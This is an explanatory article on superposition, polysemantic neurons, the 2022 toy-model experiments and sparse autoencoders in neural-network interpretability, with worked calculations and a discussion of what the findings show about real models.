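# Superposition explainers and the turn to sparse autoencoders in interpretability

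## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and dictionary learning

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute every number that passes through it, but it is much harder to say what those numbers mean. Many neurons, the smallest units of a network, do not stand for any single concept. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrates the effect in networks small enough to draw.

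Essays, videos, courses and public demonstrations then spread the idea, and from 2023 much interpretability research went into sparse autoencoders, a tool meant to undo superposition. This raises the questions of whether the explanations helped cause that shift and whether they were right about real models.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs this sum, often after applying a simple function to it. In this literature the function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

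If a sentence from a contract makes a layer of three neurons without ReLU output 2, 2 and −1, the list (2, 2, −1) is the layer's activations for that sentence. It is also a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Real layers work the same way, with hundreds or thousands of axes.

A direction is an arrow from the origin of that space. The first neuron is the arrow (1, 0, 0), but an arrow can point anywhere, such as along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which mixes all three neurons. We find how far a point lies along an arrow of length 1 by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For the contract sentence, this gives 2 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/3 + (−1) × (−1/3) = 3. A neuron in the next layer computes this sum if its weights match the arrow, so later layers can read information from a direction with very little computation.

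Suppose that legal language, and nothing else, moves the activations along that arrow. Legal language is then a feature of this layer, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, and its value for the contract sentence is 3. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features in general work this way. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and the activations are the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, where x_i is the strength of feature i. In support, Elhage and colleagues cite the arithmetic of word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also point out that most of a network's computation is linear. The hypothesis only requires the step from features to activations to be linear, so recognising legal language may still take a very nonlinear computation.

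The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, that a feature is a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough model. But they advised against committing to any definition early.

### Neurons with several meanings

If every feature had its own neuron, interpretability would be far easier, because researchers could label the neurons and follow the weights between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), a team at OpenAI, tried something close to this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and described the work in their essay *Zoom In*. Some neurons passed demanding tests. For example, the team set all the weights for a family of curve-detecting neurons by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and these handmade detectors largely mimicked the originals.

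Other neurons respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues called them polysemantic, as opposed to monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one. The best-known example, neuron 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some visual property, such as a pair of round shiny things, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element. Polysemanticity compounds along connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

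Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In a plain-language post from 2023, Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Such neurons are not rare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent. The other explanations fell short for various reasons, including that some neurons have no visible pattern, so the result does not measure polysemanticity alone.

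Whether a researcher judges a direction to be polysemantic also depends on what the researcher knows. A commenter on the same essay imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks entropy. It rises both when the system warms up and when two gases mix, so the researcher would wrongly call it polysemantic.

### Superposition and interference

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why training would produce a neuron for both cats and cars in the weights of InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has none, and the car feature is spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from everything else before mixing them back in. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later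 layer can still distinguish them. One circuit in one vision model is weak evidence for a general mechanism, and the essay presented its main claims as speculative.

Superposition, in the now-standard sense, means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, so a fourth can't be perpendicular to all of them. In high-dimensional spaces the extra directions can be close to perpendicular to the rest, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

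Superposition causes interference, the false signal that one feature produces in another because their directions overlap. For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the other two directions are both −0.5. A ReLU sets these false readings to zero, so they do no harm. But if two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true value. How much this matters depends on density, the probability p that a feature is active on a given input (sparsity, S, is 1 − p). If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, any given pair is active together on one input in ten thousand. Interference therefore does little damage when features are rare, and the gain in storage may be worth it.

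### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis that would explain it. People often use the two words interchangeably. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers and grantmakers for doing this too, and says it leads to confused project proposals.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the three-neuron layer shows. Legal language had the direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). If French text has the direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and recipes have the direction (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the three directions are perpendicular and form a rotated set of axes. The first neuron then gives a positive output for legal language and French, the second for legal language and recipes, and the third for French and recipes. Every neuron is polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because three features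 occupy three dimensions. There is also no interference, so the contract sentence (2, 2, −1) has a component of 4/3 − 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 along the French direction.

Elhage and colleagues point out that in a layer without an activation function, rotating the activations and applying the opposite rotation to the weights that follow leaves the model's outputs unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the layer's individual axes to mean anything. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, so polysemantic neurons in ReLU layers needed an explanation.

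When features are perpendicular but spread across several neurons, a rotation can align each feature with a single neuron. Older research on "disentangled" representations takes roughly this approach, looking for a small number of underlying variables. Rotation doesn't work for superposition, because there are more features than perpendicular directions to align them with.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition or rotation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, illustrates this with a small calculation. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the data contain four equally common features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word with certainty when A is present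 and otherwise splits its probability equally among three words, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. This neuron merges A and B, whereas superposition would store them in overlapping directions from which a later layer could recover them. The team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

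Those models were built for the purpose. The Alignment Forum essay's author acknowledges having no demonstration of the same thing in an ordinary model, but thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers see.

### Where the idea came from

Dictionary learning predates work on superposition. In 1996 the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, investigated why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They described a patch of an image as a sum of basic patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. A program learned the patterns by minimising the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grew when many coefficients were in use. The program learned small oriented edges, much like those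 the cells respond to, from photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. It also recovered the true components of artificial images that Olshausen and Field had assembled from known parts.

Their method allowed for more patterns than input dimensions, though the main run used 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) then studied the case with more patterns than dimensions, which they called overcomplete. Neuroscientists call the technique sparse coding, and computer scientists call it dictionary learning.

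A word embedding gives a word like "tie" a single vector, whether it means a garment or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the word's separate senses would have had, with weights that depend on how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embeddings. The new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted ones (1 means the same direction) when few pairs were merged, and it was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

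Arora and colleagues then applied sparse coding to 300-dimensional embeddings, allowing each word at most five components from a shared set of about 2,000. Four of the components for "tie" lay near "trousers" and "blouse", "season" and "league", "goalless" and "scoreline", and "wires" and "cables". The fifth lay near "soprano" and "baritone", which they consider an error, one the algorithm often makes in its last component or two. Repeated runs from different random starting points found largely the same set. Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial neural networks than this work.

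In 2020, *Zoom In* connected this line of thought to polysemantic neurons and introduced the term "superposition" to research on circuits, which are small groups of connected features. The essay also expressed hope for a way to "unfold" a network into pure features. By 2021, researchers had tried dictionary learning on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Nobody had conclusively shown that a neural network uses superposition until the toy models of 2022.

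### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning starts from activations alone and looks for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. This is hard. Even with the directions already known, finding the exact sparsest combination belongs to a class of problems (NP-hard) for which no efficient general method is known. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a fast approximation. It is a small separate network that takes in a model's activations and tries to output them again, having first rewritten them as a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. In the version that Bricken and colleagues made the reference point, with a for the activations, it consists of two formulas and a loss:

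f = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed baseline b_d, then uses the rows of the matrix W_e to compute one weighted sum for each entry of f, called a latent. It adds b_e to these sums and applies a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero, so a negative entry in b_e acts as a threshold that the sum must exceed for the latent to be active. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations. Each latent has a corresponding column of W_d, a direction of length 1. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's value, adds the results and restores the baseline. The columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

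In the loss, the squared error keeps the reconstruction â close to the original. The second term penalizes the total size of the latents, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the best latents would not be unique. For example, the three arrows at 120 degrees add up to zero, so adding half of each changes nothing. The point at the tip of the second arrow can therefore be reconstructed perfectly by latents of (0, 1, 0) or (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The latents total 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favors the first, which uses only one feature.

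The same example shows why an SAE has more latents than the layer has dimensions. With only two latents for those three features, it would have to omit one feature or represent it as a mixture. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and mostly studied one with 4,096.

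Bricken and colleagues preferred a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple method, to more powerful algorithms for two reasons. It could handle 8 billion training examples. Also, a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. They looked for a single metric that would show whether an SAE was working but found none that satisfied them, so they combined reconstruction error with counts of how often latents fired, tests on toy models and their own reading of the examples. A low loss shows only that the SAE gives a short and accurate description of the activations. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of these features or whether the features are just a convenient description after the fact.

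## What the 2022 toy-model experiments did and found

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real network, so nobody can check directly whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial data from a known list of features. They trained very small networks to pass the data through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were features and to reconstruct it afterward. They could then see from the weights whether and how the layer stored each feature.

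### Data, model and control

Each input is a list of n numbers, x_1 to x_n, each of which is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The features are independent unless an experiment links them, and they usually all have the same density, p = 1 − S. The list stands for the neurons of an imaginary large network in which every feature has its own neuron.

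The toy model squeezes this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

As in the linear representation hypothesis, h is a sum of feature directions W_i (the columns of W), each scaled by its feature's value. To read feature i back, the model takes the dot product of h and W_i, adds the bias b_i and applies a ReLU. The matrix WᵀW therefore shows all the overlap between features. Its entry for features i and j is W_i · W_j, which is how strongly feature j shows up in the reading for feature i. Without superposition, the matrix has ones on the diagonal for the stored features and zeros everywhere else.

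The model encodes with W and decodes with its transpose, Wᵀ. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a reader's explainer, argues that Wᵀ should be close to the best decoder when the columns of W are nearly perpendicular, because it would exactly undo W if they were perpendicular and of length 1. A ReLU on the middle layer would undermine this argument, and researchers could no longer identify superposition from WᵀW. For a feature that the model doesn't store, the bias can supply the feature's average value as a guess. A negative bias can also push small false readings below zero, where the output ReLU removes them.

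Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance I_i represents how much feature i helps with a task. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful in a network that classifies dog breeds.

The control is the same model without the ReLU. Mathematicians understand such linear models well. The best one keeps the m most important features and ignores the others, regardless of density. Since the two models differ only in the ReLU, any difference in their behavior must come from it.

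In the first experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the linear and ReLU models 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model stored only the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five, at first by placing pairs of less important features in opposite directions. When the features were rarest, every feature overlapped with others. Models with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

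### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, can be worked out by hand. The model has two obvious options.

It can give the whole dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. The first feature then comes through perfectly, and the model must guess the second. The best constant guess is the average, p/2, and the expected squared error is the variance of the feature. The average of x² is p × 1/3, since x² averages 1/3 when the feature is active. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a cost of

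p/3 − p²/4.

The alternative is superposition, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The middle layer then holds the difference x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If the features are 0.7 and 0, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is perfect. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 averages ∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3. This happens only when both features are active, which has probability p², so the cost is

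p²/3.

Superposition gives a lower loss than a dedicated dimension when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and rearranging gives p < 4/7. If each feature is active on one input in twenty (p = 0.05), the loss is about 0.0008 with superposition and about 0.016 with a dedicated dimension, roughly 19 times as much. If both features are always active (p = 1), the loss is 1/3 with superposition and only 1/12 with a dedicated dimension.

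The entire advantage comes from the ReLU. Without it, the weights [1, −1] leave each output off by the full value of the other feature. Even with the best bias, the loss is 2(p/3 − p²/4), twice the loss of a dedicated dimension at every density.

### The phase diagram

Features in a real network presumably differ in importance, so Elhage and colleagues varied importance and density together. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and density from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted whether the networks ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition or dedicated the dimension to it. The plot resembles a phase diagram in physics, which shows the conditions under which water is ice, liquid or steam.

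Elhage and colleagues set this beside a calculated diagram showing which of three fixed sets of weights, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], gives the lowest loss. By the same reasoning as in the equal case, if the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, superposition gives the lowest loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is 4/7 for equal importance but only 0.16 when I is 0.1. Sharing the dimension also harms the more important feature, so a minor feature is worth storing only if the two are seldom active together. At the boundary, two loss curves cross and the best weights jump from one option to another. They called this a phase change, meaning any discontinuous change.

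Some of the sharpness comes from comparing only three options. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper. He found that in part of the diagram the best weights change gradually from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurry region in the plot of trained networks. He also found a solution that the team had missed. When both features are common and important, the best weights can point the same way, each about 1/√2, so that the model outputs the average of the two features for both. With equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for a dedicated dimension with the best guess, so the threshold stays at 4/7.

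The diagram also depends on the activation function. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment with other functions and got quite different diagrams. The trade-off between storage and interference is probably general, but the exact thresholds are specific to this model.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When features are rare, most inputs that contain anything contain just one active feature. For such an input, with the feature at strength 1, the expected loss has two parts:

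Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

The sum on the left shrinks as the model represents more features at full strength. The sum on the right is interference. In the linear model, the corresponding term is I_j (W_i · W_j)², which penalises any overlap between feature directions. With the ReLU, directions that point away from each other cause no interference as long as only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. When features are equally important, the bias is zero and the number of stored features is fixed, the problem becomes one of spreading points over a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their energy.

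To see which arrangements training would produce, Elhage and colleagues gave models 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured each feature's share of a dimension, which they called its dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the model represents feature i, and the denominator adds up how much every feature, including i itself, lies along feature i's direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and an ignored feature has D = 0. When three features form a triangle, the other two are at 120 degrees to feature i and contribute (−1/2)² = 1/4 each, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

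The team expected neither of the patterns that followed. The average number of dimensions per stored feature didn't change smoothly with density but stuck at 1 and then, over a wide range, at 1/2. At 1/2, the model stores about 60 of the 400 features, in 30 pairs that point in opposite directions (antipodal pairs). Individual features also clustered at particular fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

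| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A 30-dimensional space can contain flat pentagons because the model divides it into small perpendicular subspaces and puts one shape in each, so features in different shapes don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an antipodal pair. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, whereas an even split would give every feature 3/5.

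Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two members of the team, later reported that the shapes tend to be more regular when more features have to fit in the same space and when training lasts longer. The shapes distort when features differ. In a model that arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, the team made one feature rarer than the others, and its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

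Training proceeded in jumps. In one model whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, some features switched abruptly between fractions of a dimension during training, and the loss dropped at the same moments. The team suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps like these, but the toy models can't establish that.

### Features that occur together

The experiments described so far used independent features, but real features are often correlated. An image with fur, for example, probably also has ears and eyes. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained models on features that were always active together, and on features that were never active together.

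Training tended to give features that occur together perpendicular directions, which kept them from interfering with each other. If there were too few dimensions for this, it gave them similar directions. Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions, where they could share a dimension without interfering. One model had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, with each set always active as a group. Features within each set were almost perpendicular, but they overlapped with features in the other set. A researcher who looked only at inputs from one set would find hardly any superposition, even though the model as a whole is in superposition.

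If correlated features are also common, the model may store only their sum, in one direction, and discard the difference between them. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, all six features kept their own directions when the density was below about 0.05. The pairs merged one by one as the density rose, and all three had merged above about 0.25. Later layers cannot recover the separate features from a merged direction. Storing many separate features in overlapping directions therefore depends on the features being both rare and fairly independent.

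### From directions to neurons

The main toy model has no activation function on its middle layer, so the individual neurons there have no special meaning. This means it can't be used to explain why real networks have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. To study that question, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer and trained models with five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. These small models were hard to train well, so the team trained 1,000 for each density shown and kept the one with the lowest loss.

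At densities above about 0.5, each of the five neurons represented one feature, and the five least important of the ten features were not represented. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons still had one feature each, while the other two shared three features. Below about 0.08 every neuron was polysemantic, and below about 0.04 each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

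This experiment is the closest to the original puzzle, since monosemantic and polysemantic neurons appear side by side in one layer. But the task doesn't require the ReLU in the middle, and training removes its effect whenever possible. If the neurons have biases, for instance, training raises the biases until every neuron stays in the positive range, where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The team considered this a serious weakness and moved on to a task that requires the ReLU, computing absolute values.

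### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give wrong answers. Superposition offers a simple way to create them. If an attacker changes the input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), a model that dedicates its one dimension to the first feature still outputs 1 for that feature, but a model that stores both features in that dimension, with weights [1, −1], outputs 0.9. With many features in superposition, an attacker can make tiny changes to all the features that overlap with the target, and the errors add up. Superposition works worst when many features are active at once, as they are in this kind of attack.

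Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes a model more vulnerable to small adversarial changes to its input, limiting each change to a tenth of the size of an average input. The usual method of finding such changes, following the gradient of the loss, worked poorly because the ReLUs were at zero most of the time, so the researchers calculated the most damaging change to each feature directly. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

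"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether training a model to resist adversarial attacks reduces superposition. It did, but eliminating superposition required training against attacks of 80 per cent of the input's size, which no longer count as small changes. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, since other theories explain such examples without it. The toy result shows only that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

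### What a known ground truth can and cannot establish

The study is convincing about its own models because their features are known in advance. In a real network, a researcher who finds overlapping directions has to argue that they are the model's features and not just a convenient description. In the toy models, the data specifies the features, WᵀW shows how each one is represented, and the linear control rules out the possibility that any small network would represent features this way. Ordinary training finds superposition when it lowers the loss, which had been in dispute.

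The same design limits what the experiments can show about real models. Elhage and colleagues built in the assumptions that features are rare, that they outnumber dimensions, and that each is a single number, so the results can't provide evidence for any of these. The team gave reasons for some of these assumptions. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and language models store information about more obscure people than they could plausibly have neurons for. Other choices were arbitrary, such as spreading feature values evenly between 0 and 1.

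Some of the findings are more sensitive to these choices than others. The shapes depend on features being independent, as the experiments with correlated features show. The main experiments always treated a feature as a single number, so they are little guide to something like an object's orientation, which may need several. The toy model was trained to reproduce every feature, weighted by importance, whereas a language model is trained to predict text and may never need to read most features back out. Even if the phase diagram is right, nobody can yet place a real feature on it, because the densities and importances of real features are unknown. The team listed estimating them among its open questions.

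Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They were much less sure about the geometry and the learning dynamics. The geometry seemed to them in some ways "too elegant to be true", and they thought it was probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the geometry carries over. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, so a large layer can keep the interference between any two features small without arranging them in regular shapes.

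"Toy Models of Superposition" cites earlier observations that fit its toy models as evidence that superposition occurs in real models. In InceptionV1, for example, the share of polysemantic neurons increases in later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German and Dutch. This evidence is fairly weak, because the observations came before the toy models, nobody had measured how often the features occur, and polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

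### The paper as an explanation

The paper opens with a figure of five features in two dimensions. Because the layer has only two dimensions, the figure can show the network's entire representation, with each feature drawn as an arrow from the centre. When all the features are always active, two arrows stand at right angles and the other three features are missing. At a sparsity of 80 per cent, four arrows form two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, all five form a pentagon. These drawings show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and that it does so when features are rarely active.

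The figure also suggests larger overlaps between features than a large layer would have. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and arrows further apart have one of −0.81, whereas the directions in a large layer would be almost perpendicular. The figure also makes the result look easier to obtain than it was. In their later experiments with five features in two dimensions, the team had to train each model several times and keep the best run, because training often got stuck in a worse arrangement.

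Elhage and colleagues published the work as a web article and recommended reading it in that form. A linked notebook lets readers retrain the models behind the pentagon figure and a few others in a browser, and another reproduces the calculated phase diagrams. After publication, the team added comments, replications and follow-up results from other researchers to the web version.

Those comments are the best record of specialists' first reactions to the paper, although they lean favourable. The first commenters were researchers the team had invited after discussing early results with them. McGrath called the work an important contribution. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI described the toy models as "very simple and elegant" and found the results surprisingly easy to replicate. They reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities and the jumps during training. Redwood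 and McGrath reproduced the phase diagrams. These groups wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code can't explain the findings. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, later replicated the basic results and the experiments with neurons.

Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer built on the work by looking for ways to prevent polysemantic neurons in toy models. Schiefer had also worked on the original paper. They obtained monosemantic neurons by giving the models more neurons and changing how training started and proceeded. In their comment, they wrote that this didn't seem to reduce performance, at least in some limits, so polysemanticity in a trained model isn't always necessary for a low loss. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture took up the original paper's suggestion of using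 dictionary learning to deal with superposition, and credited the paper with inspiring their early experiments with sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic researchers were still using toy models three years later. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used them to study how superposition affects the weights that connect features. They regard this as a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to understanding its circuits as a whole.

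## The theory that a network simulates a larger sparse one

The toy models show that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also proposed the bolder hypothesis that trained networks in general are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". For a language model, the larger network would be a much wider version in which every feature has its own neuron and only a few neurons are active on any input. According to the hypothesis, the real model does the same thing with the same features, but in fewer neurons and with interference.

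The hypothesis requires the real network both to store the larger network's features and to compute with them, because each layer of the larger network would compute new features from earlier ones. The main toy model tests only storage, since its task is to reproduce the features it receives.

### How much a layer can store

The number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which can give the impression that a layer has nearly unlimited room. Elhage and colleagues derived a much tighter limit from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. In various settings, recovering a list of n numbers, of which at most k are nonzero, takes at least k log(n/k) measurements, times a constant. If every feature has density p, about pn features are active at once, so the number of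 dimensions must be at least

m ≈ −n p log p,

again times a constant. The number of features is therefore only proportional to the number of dimensions, at a rate that depends on how rare the features are. If we ignore the constant and use natural logarithms, a density of 1 in 100 allows about 22 features per dimension, and a density of 1 in 1,000 allows about 145. The exponential figure applies only if the number of simultaneously active features stays fixed while the total grows.

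Storing features is also only useful if they can be read back, which in the toy models required a ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares decoders for two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of their variance, but a purely linear one leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

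### The absolute-value experiment

To test the computing half, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. Active features now took values between −1 and 1, and the network had separate weights into and out of its middle layer:

h = ReLU(W_1x)

y′ = ReLU(W_2h + b)

Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of one feature, because abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is −0.7, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7. The task requires the ReLU in the middle, so training can't bypass it as it did in the earlier experiment with neurons. With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this arrangement.

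The next experiment used 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. If each neuron serves a single feature, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron served a single feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at 0.1, and every neuron was highly polysemantic at 0.001. Between those two densities, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature. Some neurons in language models look similar, with a clear theme in the examples that activate them most strongly and a mixture in those that activate them more weakly.

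The team also worked out how some of the shared neurons avoid errors. In one pattern, a neuron computes ReLU(2x_1 − ½x_2) and feeds into the outputs for features 1 and 2 with weights of ½ and 2. If x_1 is 0 and x_2 is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which adds a false ¼ to the first output and the correct 1 to the second. If x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 0, its value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever x_1 is positive. In this case, it pushes that output below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. The outputs can still be wrong when both features are active, but rare features are seldom active together.

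The experiment shows that ordinary training can find weights that let shared neurons perform useful nonlinear computation. It's weaker evidence that networks compute in superposition in general. Each output depends on a single input, so the network never has to combine features, and the inputs aren't compressed. The loss also doesn't measure how much extra computation superposition provides, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Elhage and colleagues left open whether absolute value is representative or idiosyncratic.

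### The argument for dictionary learning

If the larger network exists in this sense, an obvious goal for interpretability is to recover it. The case for using dictionary learning to do this, and for expecting the result to help with safety, depends on five premises.

1. Discrete features exist. Elhage and colleagues assumed that activations break down into features whose meanings don't depend on one another's values, and cited the many interpretable neurons and directions that researchers had found. The premise fails if a model's representations form a continuum that we could divide up in many equally good ways.

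2. Features are directions. The 2022 paper argued for this but didn't test it. It fails if a model packs information nonlinearly and unpacks it over several layers. The team constructed an example of this but expected it to be inefficient for real networks.

3. Features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. The experiments demonstrated that *if* the data are like this, training can produce superposition. That real data are like this was an assumption. If a model's features fit into its dimensions, there is no superposition to undo, and a dictionary much larger than the layer may split up things that the model treats as one.

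4. Sparse coding can recover the features. The original paper didn't test this. Compressed sensing doesn't guarantee it either, because compressed sensing starts from known directions, whereas sparse coding has to find them. Shi and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Cui and colleagues in which even the best possible sparse autoencoders recover the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions.

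5. A complete list of features would support claims about what a model will not do. This was an argument, not a result. Elhage and colleagues didn't expect to show that a model has no feature for deception, since a model that represents the world will probably represent deception too. They hoped for subtler claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Such a claim fails if the list is incomplete, or if researchers can't tell which connections between features matter.

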